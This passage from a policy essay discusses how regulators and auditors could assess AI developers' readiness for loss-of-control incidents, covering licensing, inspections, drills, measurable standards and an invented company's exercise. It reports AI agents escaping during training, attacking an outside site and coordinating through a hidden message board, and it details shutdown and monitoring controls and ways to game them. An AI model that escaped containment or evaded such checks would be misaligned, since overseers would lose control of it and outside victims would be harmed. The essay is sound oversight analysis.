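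The FRONTIER Act follows this approach. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The government would have to revoke the licence if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. In the last case, the IVO would keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

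That exception is one of the best ideas in the bill. An assessor that reports that the night team can't stop a training run is safe even if the company does nothing and a disaster follows, while one that keeps quiet to please the company risks its whole business. Some IVOs may respond by recommending everything they can think of, so the government would need to check that long lists don't obscure the important warnings.

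A third possibility is a body modelled on the PCAOB, the US overseer of companies' financial auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It registers audit firms, writes standards for their work, and can fine or bar them. It also inspects a selection of their audits, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for most others. Ee and colleagues suggest an audit oversight board for AI that would work similarly.

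Serious AI incidents are rare, so a licensing authority that waits for a verified model to fail may not discover an assessor's poor work for years. An inspector can find it sooner, for example by seeing in a recent file that the assessor accepted a shutdown procedure without asking anyone to demonstrate it.

The PCAOB's inspections of auditors expose poor audits but have not eliminated them. Its staff reported that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately select riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. It is still high for a profession with settled standards and more than twenty years of inspections, and a new profession of AI assessors would be unlikely to do better at first.

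These approaches can be combined. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. If the Under Secretary used this power regularly, it would serve much of the purpose of PCAOB inspections. Hospital oversight is a precedent for combining approaches, since the government approves the private accreditors and still investigates complaints itself.

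### Examiners on the government's payroll

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would place federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model is being built. NIST, national laboratories and several other agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and publish it within six months. The scale would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The proposal is not signed by any person or organisation, so readers can't tell what interests lie behind it.

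The developer wouldn't choose these examiners or pay them directly, so they would have no contract to lose. They would also be present when something went wrong. Bank supervisors and resident inspectors at nuclear plants work this way, and the proposal cites both industries as models.

The paper justifies early review on the grounds that once an incident occurs "it's already too late to prevent the harm". This is true of some incidents, but the Hugging Face attack lasted about two days, and a faster response could have stopped it partway. Nuclear regulators try to prevent accidents and also make plants rehearse for them. A hazard scale for AI could likewise require preparation, such as a tested shutdown at one level and a round-the-clock response team at the next.

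Government examiners would also have drawbacks. The proposal limits their work to national security, which might exclude cases where an AI agent harms ordinary businesses. Agencies would compete with AI companies for specialists, usually while offering much lower salaries. An administration could also use its examiners against a company it disliked, or to protect one it favored.

### Who chooses and who pays

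Many of these proposals let the developer choose and pay its assessor. Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that assessors will then compete on speed and low cost, and demand no more safety than the government requires.

Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundles. If an employee of one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient rival. The agencies had government approval, as IVOs would. Scholl argues that the agencies behaved rationally, because refusing the business would have lost them customers at once, while the penalties for bad ratings were years away and never large enough to threaten their survival.

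Scholl's second example is accounting. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Clients abandoned Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts, but Scholl says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

The incentives may be worse in AI than in credit ratings, where investors at least wanted to know whether they would be repaid. A customer who buys access to a model bears little of the harm if the model helps someone attack a hospital, so Scholl expects some buyers to see a lenient assessor as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

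METR's experience suggests that payment is only one source of pressure on assessors. METR doesn't accept payment for assessing developers, yet one of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back. A legal right of access would remove some of this pressure, but only if the developer couldn't choose a friendlier organisation the next year. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to make a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, but it doesn't stop them from hiring a different auditor after an unfavourable result.

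The most direct answer is for someone other than the developer to choose the assessor. Newsom's panel suggested that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. Scholl notes that reformers also discussed random assignment for rating agencies, but he thinks assigning IVOs this way would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods, because an IVO with an excellent new test would get no more work than a mediocre one. This is a serious drawback, but officials could reduce it by giving more assignments to IVOs whose findings others have replicated, so that IVOs compete on accuracy.

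Pooled fees would separate paying an assessor from choosing one. Every developer would pay into a common fund according to its size, and the fund would pay the assessors. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a similar fee on listed companies, although those companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The California panel's proposed surcharge on audit fees would instead fund CalCompute, a public computing service, and developers could still pay their auditors directly.

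Liability could also make assessors careful, but under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed IVO for careless work if a catastrophe occurred. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an agent emptied a bank's accounts in such a catastrophe, the bank couldn't sue the IVO even for knowingly ignoring the danger.

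Without some protection from liability, good assessors might not apply for a licence. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a non-profit with a few dozen staff couldn't pay a claim that large or easily insure against it. A cap on liability would be a better compromise than near-total immunity. An IVO that could lose up to five times its yearly fee for careless work would have a reason to be thorough but could probably still buy insurance.

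That leaves the loss of a licence as the bill's main threat, and Scholl's point about delay applies here too. Redoing some assessments would make that threat more immediate. Suppose the government picked one IVO report in five at random and chose a second IVO to redo the work. An IVO that filed two reports a year would face its first check after two and a half years on average, far sooner than most assessors could expect a catastrophe to expose poor work.

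Under the Accord, companies choose their own auditors, who need no licence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public commitment. But the Accord doesn't define what makes an auditor independent, so it would be hard to accuse a company of breaking its commitment by hiring a lenient one.

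In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged senators to make audits mandatory and to have the government, instead of the companies, set the standards. Scholl's argument suggests that the second request is more important, because assessors who compete for customers will tend to be only as strict as the standards require.

### The shortage of assessors

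Mandatory assessment requires enough qualified assessors. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release, says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). His bill also allows for a shortage of government capacity by letting a developer release its model if the NSA doesn't finish the review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

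Assessment teams so far are small. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo will have six at OpenAI for four months. If five developers came under the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, IVOs would have to give the government at least ten reports a year, each covering much more than either team has taken on. Even six people per developer would mean 30 people working all year. For comparison, the PCAOB, which only oversees auditors, had a budget of about $400 million in 2025.

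The bill's drafters seem to have expected a shortage of IVOs. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the government first licensed one with the capacity to do the work. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first suitable IVO were licensed on the day the rules were due, developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. Any delay in licensing would postpone both dates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also have to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs.

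Assessing incident response would take fewer people than the other parts of assessing AI developers. The NRC spends between 90 and 97 hours on a graded nuclear exercise, including the review of the scenario. Running such exercises twice a year at five AI developers would take 900 to 970 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. People who understand both emergency management and AI agents would be hard to find, but a regulator would need only a handful. It could start with these exercises while the wider profession of AI assessors grows.

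### Internal audit and the board

A developer can also employ internal auditors, who check other employees' work and usually report to the board of directors so that the managers they criticise can't easily silence them. Under the Accord, each company should have an internal team that checks whether its controls work and whether problems get fixed. A committee of independent directors should oversee the reports of both this team and the outside auditor. The EU's code also calls for an internal audit function or an equivalent.

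Internal auditors are well placed to examine incident response because they are there all year. They can read every alert that staff dismissed last month, attend drills without warning, and ask engineers follow-up questions in person. An outside assessor who visits twice a year can use the internal auditors' files to decide where to look, then repeat a sample of the checks to see whether the files are reliable. If the internal team tested 40 alerts, the outsider might retest five of them and test ten others that the team had skipped.

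Internal auditors depend on the company they examine for their pay and careers. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers after their dealings with outsiders, whatever the reason for it, will make some employees careful about what they write down. To protect internal auditors from the managers they examine, listed companies usually require the board's audit committee to approve the hiring and firing of the chief internal auditor. Since 2002, US law has also made that committee, rather than the managers, responsible for appointing the outside auditor. An AI developer could adopt both rules now.

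The National Law Review notes that the Accord doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A committee that meets every three months and receives a long report could easily do nothing. Setting a deadline in advance would help. For example, if an auditor reported that a team couldn't stop its own tests, the committee might have a week to either order a pause or write down why work should continue.

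OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, ten days after the alert on 27 June. An internal auditor who read the alert log every week would have had time to notice the message board and ask the committee to delay the restart. An outside assessor who visited every six months would most likely not have learned about the message board until the autumn.

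## What a measurable standard for AI developers could contain

An official writing the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could start from researchers' existing proposals. Researchers agree on much of what a developer should prepare, but they write less about how well those preparations should work, so an assessor would have trouble grading a company against their advice. Most of this advice can be made measurable, although each measure also gives companies a new way to appear prepared when they are not.

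### What researchers ask developers to prepare

The common core is a set of advance arrangements for quickly limiting what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of limit: blocking certain users, capping how often people can use the model, removing particular capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. The range matters because a company that can only shut its model down will hesitate to do so. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, likewise calls for containment to be "rapid and flexible". It also calls for regular exercises and escalation protocols, which set out whom to tell and who decides as an incident grows.

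Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, add blameless postmortems, reviews that look for causes without punishing anyone. But they focus mainly on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, in a "playbook" for policymakers, call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but most of their practical advice is to give a model as few permissions as possible. Fewer permissions also make a response easier, since a team can stop an agent that holds one password faster than an agent that holds twenty.

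Researchers disagree about what counts as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control: a "deviation" that is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss that causes great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" loss that is permanent and as bad as human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only catastrophes. On these scales, the attack on Hugging Face would probably be a deviation or too small to count. A standard for developers needs to include smaller incidents, or it would cover none of those they have had.

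US agencies supplied a lower starting point on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls, and a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become one. Neither definition requires anyone to be hurt, so both are much more useful to an assessor than a scale of catastrophes. However, the agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed if an attacker tricks it with hidden instructions, so a developer would need a separate rule for such cases.

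Gruetzemacher recommends different responses depending on the cause. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers should cut them off, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a model is deliberately resisting control, people should authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have checked that relaxing it is safe. This approach makes sense once staff know the cause, but a night team often won't, as in the antiviral case, so the immediate response should work in both situations. It should also fail safe, as Gruetzemacher proposes, so that a model loses its connections if something disables the shutdown mechanism.

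Turning a model back on is nearly as risky. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. O'Brien and colleagues want outsiders to help test the repair. They also suggest exceptions in service contracts, so that uptime guarantees don't pressure a company to restore a dangerous model. Under the October practices, operators should confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting a model, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). OpenAI's restart on 7 July, after which agents were soon back on the internet, is a good argument for including these checks in a standard.

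### Eleven requirements and how to check them

Under the simplest kind of standard, an assessor checks only whether something exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. Anyone can check this, but a country meets the criterion even if its only exercise went badly. The table below lists measures intended to show how well each arrangement works. Numbers marked † are illustrative, and the others come from existing rules, proposals or company targets.

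| Requirement | Measure | Evidence | Access needed | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written triggers | Two reviewers who apply the criteria to 20 past alerts agree on at least 18† | The criteria and the alerts | Confidential records | Write a precise trigger that almost nothing would reach |
| Detection | Monitoring notices at least 8 of 10 staged events†, and staff hear within 30 minutes | Staged events | Permission to stage them on live systems | Count only the events that monitoring caught |
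| Authority to stop a model | On every sampled shift†, somebody can order a stop without asking anyone | Rotas, written delegations, interviews | Private talks with staff the assessor picks | Name a role whose holder always rings a vice-president first |
| Time to restrict access | A training run, an internal agent and a public model each stop within 30 minutes of the order† | Timed drills | Live systems or a close copy | Time the switch on an idle test machine |
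| Fallback for essential customers | Every essential customer has a plan for losing the model, and five have tried theirs† | Plans, calls to customers | Customer names and permission to call | Add a contract clause that no customer has read |
| Preserved records | The assessor can reconstruct 20 sampled agent actions† from logs that agents can't alter and the company keeps for a year† | The logs and their permissions | Log storage | Adopt a good policy but leave the logs where agents can edit them |
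| Round-the-clock contacts | Suppliers and governments answer within 15 minutes, and an outsider's report reaches duty staff within an hour† | Test calls at random times | Contact list | Keep a list that nobody has rung |
| Notification | Governments hear within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and victims within 24 hours† | Alert logs, messages | Internal messages | Start the clock when the lawyers confirm the incident |
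| Exercises | Two a year, at least one of them operations-based, plus an unannounced drill† | Observation, after-action reports | Permission to attend | Repeat an easy scenario with the same people |
| Checks before restart | Staff test monitoring, logs, network limits and shutdown before every restart | Dated test results | Restart records | Sign the checklist afterwards |
| Corrections | Staff finish 90 per cent by the original deadline†, including all serious ones† | List of findings, repeat tests | All after-action reports and a return visit | Move the deadline, or fix a fault by writing a policy |

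OpenAI chose the 30-minute target for alerting its own staff. US nuclear plants have 15 minutes to notify the authorities, accredited hospitals hold two exercises a year, and the FRONTIER Act contains the 72-hour deadline. These numbers have at least been through some discussion, but they would still need testing at AI developers.

The idea of timing a shutdown comes from *Taking control* (2023), which proposed drills to measure how long regulators need to halt a training run or withdraw access to a model. The time limit should depend on how fast the harm could grow. Half an hour would have been quick enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, but may be far too slow in other cases. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned of agent failures that could outpace human responders. For such failures, a developer would need an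 automatic stop, and the assessor would time that instead.

The one-year limit for logs is an example, but recent delays suggest that 90 days would be too short. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach in May by its Gemini model. Under a 90-day rule, Google could have deleted the relevant logs about a month before it confirmed the breach. Investigators also can't count on reproducing an incident later, because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes. The October practices therefore call for operators to preserve the model's weights and its environment as far as an investigation needs them.

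The TechRadar article also criticises the October practices for neglecting victims. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says about half involved actions that reached an outside party. A victim may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did, so the table includes a test of whether a stranger's report reaches someone who can act on it.

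An assessor couldn't check any of the eleven requirements from public documents alone. Confidential records would be enough to check a few of them, such as written triggers and checks before restart. The most informative measures require private interviews or access to live systems, which developers are more reluctant to offer.

### An assessment of an invented developer

Suppose an assessor examines Northmoor, an invented company that runs its models on two rented computing clusters.

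The assessor first reads Northmoor's plan and finds it good except for one flaw. The duty lead can stop any model, and staff must pause a run if an agent makes an unauthorised connection to the internet. But the 72-hour deadline for telling the government starts only when the legal department confirms an incident, so a slow legal review could postpone it for weeks.

Next, the assessor picks four duty leads from the rota and talks to each privately. Three say they would stop a training run on their own authority. The fourth says they would ring the head of research first, because a colleague who stopped a run last year got a lecture about the cost. Two reviewers then apply Northmoor's written triggers to 20 past alerts and agree on 19.

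The unannounced exercise takes place six weeks later. As in the European bank tests, only a small control team knows about it, and that team can call it off if a real incident begins. A harmless program imitates an escaped agent by sending dummy data from both clusters to an outside server. The assessor owns the server and plays the role of the victim.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 02:40 | The program makes its first outside connection |
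| 02:58 | Monitoring raises an alert |
| 03:06 | The duty lead answers the page |
| 03:24 | The duty lead concludes that the activity is unauthorised and orders a stop |
| 04:11 | Staff confirm that the program has stopped on the first cluster |
| 06:24 | Staff find the program on the second cluster and stop it there |
| Friday, 10:00 | Northmoor tells the server's owner |

The first cluster takes 47 minutes to stop because the duty lead's password for the shutdown tool has expired. The complete stop takes three hours. To avoid a false alarm, the control team intercepts Northmoor's call to the government. So the assessor calls the number openly the next day, and reaches someone who changed jobs in the spring.

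The assessor follows a rule borrowed from nuclear inspectors and makes no comments until Northmoor has finished its own after-action report. Northmoor's staff identify the expired password and the late call to the server's owner, but they treat the second cluster as a separate incident and give 04:11 as the time of containment.

The assessor then grades each fault found as serious if it could let a real incident continue, or moderate if it would delay a warning or outside help.

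| Finding | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A complete stop took three hours, and Northmoor's report says 47 minutes | Exercise, after-action report | Serious |
| One of four duty leads would ask permission before stopping a run | Interviews | Serious |
| The victim heard after more than 30 hours, against a limit of 24 | Exercise | Moderate |
| The government contact was out of date | Test call | Moderate |
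| The reporting deadline starts too late | Plan | Moderate |
| The duty lead answered 8 minutes after the alert | Exercise | Met |
| Reviewers agreed on 19 of 20 past alerts | Records | Met |
| Cutting off paying customers | None | Not tested |

Someone who had only read the plan would have found one moderate fault. The assessor publishes the grades without averaging them. It also includes the untested item, because a customer might otherwise assume Northmoor had passed it.

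Northmoor gets 60 days to correct the serious faults. A new password would not be enough, because it would not help staff find an agent on the second cluster. The assessor returns at a different time of day and repeats the stop on both clusters, with the duty lead who had wanted to ask permission.

### What a run of successful drills proves

Suppose Northmoor then stops its models successfully in ten drills out of ten. This sounds close to perfect, but ten drills are a small sample. If each drill has the same chance *p* of success and the drills are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 per cent lower bound is the success rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

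**pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)**

At any lower success rate, the clean run would be even less likely.

| Drills, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A shutdown that fails about one time in four could therefore still pass all ten drills. A single failure among the ten would reduce the bound to about 61 per cent. Northmoor would need almost 30 years to complete 59 drills at two a year, but little more than a year at one a week. This is a good reason to practise small, cheap tasks often, including the shutdown itself, and to save large exercises for checking whether teams work together.

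Real drills provide weaker evidence than the table suggests because they are not independent. If the same skilled duty lead runs every drill, the tenth success adds little evidence to the first nine. Suppose Northmoor's 20 drills consist of two teams each repeating one scenario ten times. If the repeats add no information, Northmoor has only two independent results, and its lower bound is 22 per cent instead of 86.

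The formula also applies only to events that resemble the drills. A company that practises only on Tuesday afternoons learns very little about how it would respond on a Sunday night. The staged program at Northmoor did not conceal its activity, whereas a real agent might suppress the alert. The company may also have replaced half its computers since the last drill. No formula corrects for these differences, but an assessor can reduce them by choosing the time, team and scenario at random, and by counting every drill, including those the company abandoned halfway.

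OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes far more tests. Teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI could soon collect far more than 59 results this way, but thousands of attempts by similar models on the same system do not count as thousands of independent tests. The attempts also test whether the barriers hold rather than how staff respond when one fails.

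As in graded nuclear exercises, an assessor learns more from a failure than from a success, and can often identify a cause, such as Northmoor's expired password. Assessors should therefore use drills mainly to find faults. When they report successes, it would be better to state how many there were and under what conditions than to claim that a company is "95 per cent reliable".

### Freezing a changing field

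A formal standard could be out of date by the time companies adopt it. ISO reviews its standards every five years (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*), and ChatGPT did not exist five years before the Hugging Face attack. Companies can revise their own safety frameworks much faster, but *Safety Frameworks and Standards* found that these often omit basic information, such as why the company chose a particular threshold.

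The proposals themselves provide good evidence for this objection. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023 about models that customers were already using. A standard based on their work would have been sensible at the time, but it might not have covered tests and training runs, where the agents escaped in 2026.

However, much of their advice still holds. Developers still need someone with the authority to stop a model, a way to reach their computing suppliers, and a fallback for essential customers. A standard could keep these requirements fixed and apply them to every model a developer runs, whether or not customers can use it. It could put the time limits and scenarios in an annex and require that annex to be revised every year and after each serious incident.

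According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide to cover AI and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The last two versions of the guide came out 13 years apart, so it would be reassuring if NIST set a date for the next one.

### Gaming the measures

A good measure is hard for a company to improve without also improving its incident response. This matters because companies will try to score well with as little effort as they can. Rehearsing shutdowns every week only to improve a rating is harmless, since the developer still gets better at shutdowns. But a developer that times the off switch on an idle machine improves its rating without becoming any better prepared for an incident.

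An assessor can make cheating harder by choosing the shifts, alerts and interviewees, and by pairing measures so that gaming one worsens the other. For example, a team that shuts down everything at the first odd alert will have an excellent shutdown time but will do a lot of unnecessary damage. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that developers may suspend entire systems when they can't tell how far an incident has spread. The assessor should therefore also count how many customers lost access even though the incident itself hadn't affected them.

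Incident counts are especially easy to game, and Zhang and colleagues list underreporting among the risks of self-governance. A standard could instead credit developers for finding and correcting their own faults, as nuclear inspectors do. Blameless reviews would also help, although engineers may be less frank if they expect the whole review to become public. The developer could publish the faults and corrections without names.

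### Incidents nobody has rehearsed

The hardest objection to answer is that the next serious incident may be unlike anything anyone has practised. For example, a drill based on stolen weights won't teach a team what to do about agents that communicate through a shared server.

A team can respond well without understanding what is happening, as the night team did in the antiviral case. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for unidentified risks by giving them general severity thresholds, temporary restrictions to use while they investigate, and clear rules on whom to tell. An assessor could test this by giving the duty team an event that fits none of its playbooks. The team would pass if it made the situation safe and called the right people, even if it never found the cause.

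Far-fetched exercises can also expose ordinary weaknesses. RAND has run several with policymakers. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants faced a robot insurgency and afterwards wanted a detailed response plan in place before any crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues) reports that governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share, and that international negotiations moved too slowly. Both problems would matter in almost any AI emergency, so the details of the scenario make little difference.

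The objection is still partly right. Gruetzemacher's worst cases involve shutting down networks or power supplies, which no developer can rehearse alone. In those cases, an assessor could check only whether the company would quickly give the authorities enough information to act. Staff may also fail to recognise that something new is an incident, as OpenAI's responders did with the agents' message board. A drill can reveal this weakness only if someone thinks of a similar situation first, so an assessor should publish which kinds of incident the exercises covered.

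### Released model weights

Most of the requirements assume that the developer can still turn the model off. A developer loses that ability when it releases a model's weights for anyone to download because, as with stolen weights, it can't restrict other people's copies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude such models from their proposal. Somani and colleagues add that people can use and modify these models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect.

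If a developer has released a model's weights, an assessor should record the time to restrict access as "impossible" rather than "not applicable", which would suggest that the developer had no need to do so. The decision to release the weights is the last point at which the developer can contain the model, so it deserves the same scrutiny as an emergency shutdown. The assessor could ask who approved the release, whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards deliberately removed, and what the developer would do if the decision proved wrong.

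A developer could also offer the model as an online service for several months before releasing the weights. If customers discovered a dangerous capability in that time, the developer could still withdraw the model. This would catch some problems but not those that appear only after users modify the weights.

The requirements for contacts, notification, exercises and corrections still apply after release. The scenario for an exercise might be that researchers discover that a model released six months earlier can help someone build a weapon. The assessor would measure how long the developer took to warn governments, the main download sites and computing suppliers, and whether the warning contained information they could use. Zhang and colleagues point out that suppliers can cut off a model's access to the hardware it needs to spread on its own. This could stop a model running on thousands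 of rented machines, but not someone running a copy on their own computers.

Released weights also create work for other developers. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company's weights leak, and people use the leaked model to get past the safeguards on a rival's more capable one. The rival considers keeping access open for its approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. Before restoring service, it trains its defences against a copy of the leaked model. Even a developer that keeps all its weights private should therefore rehearse at least one incident that starts with another developer's model.
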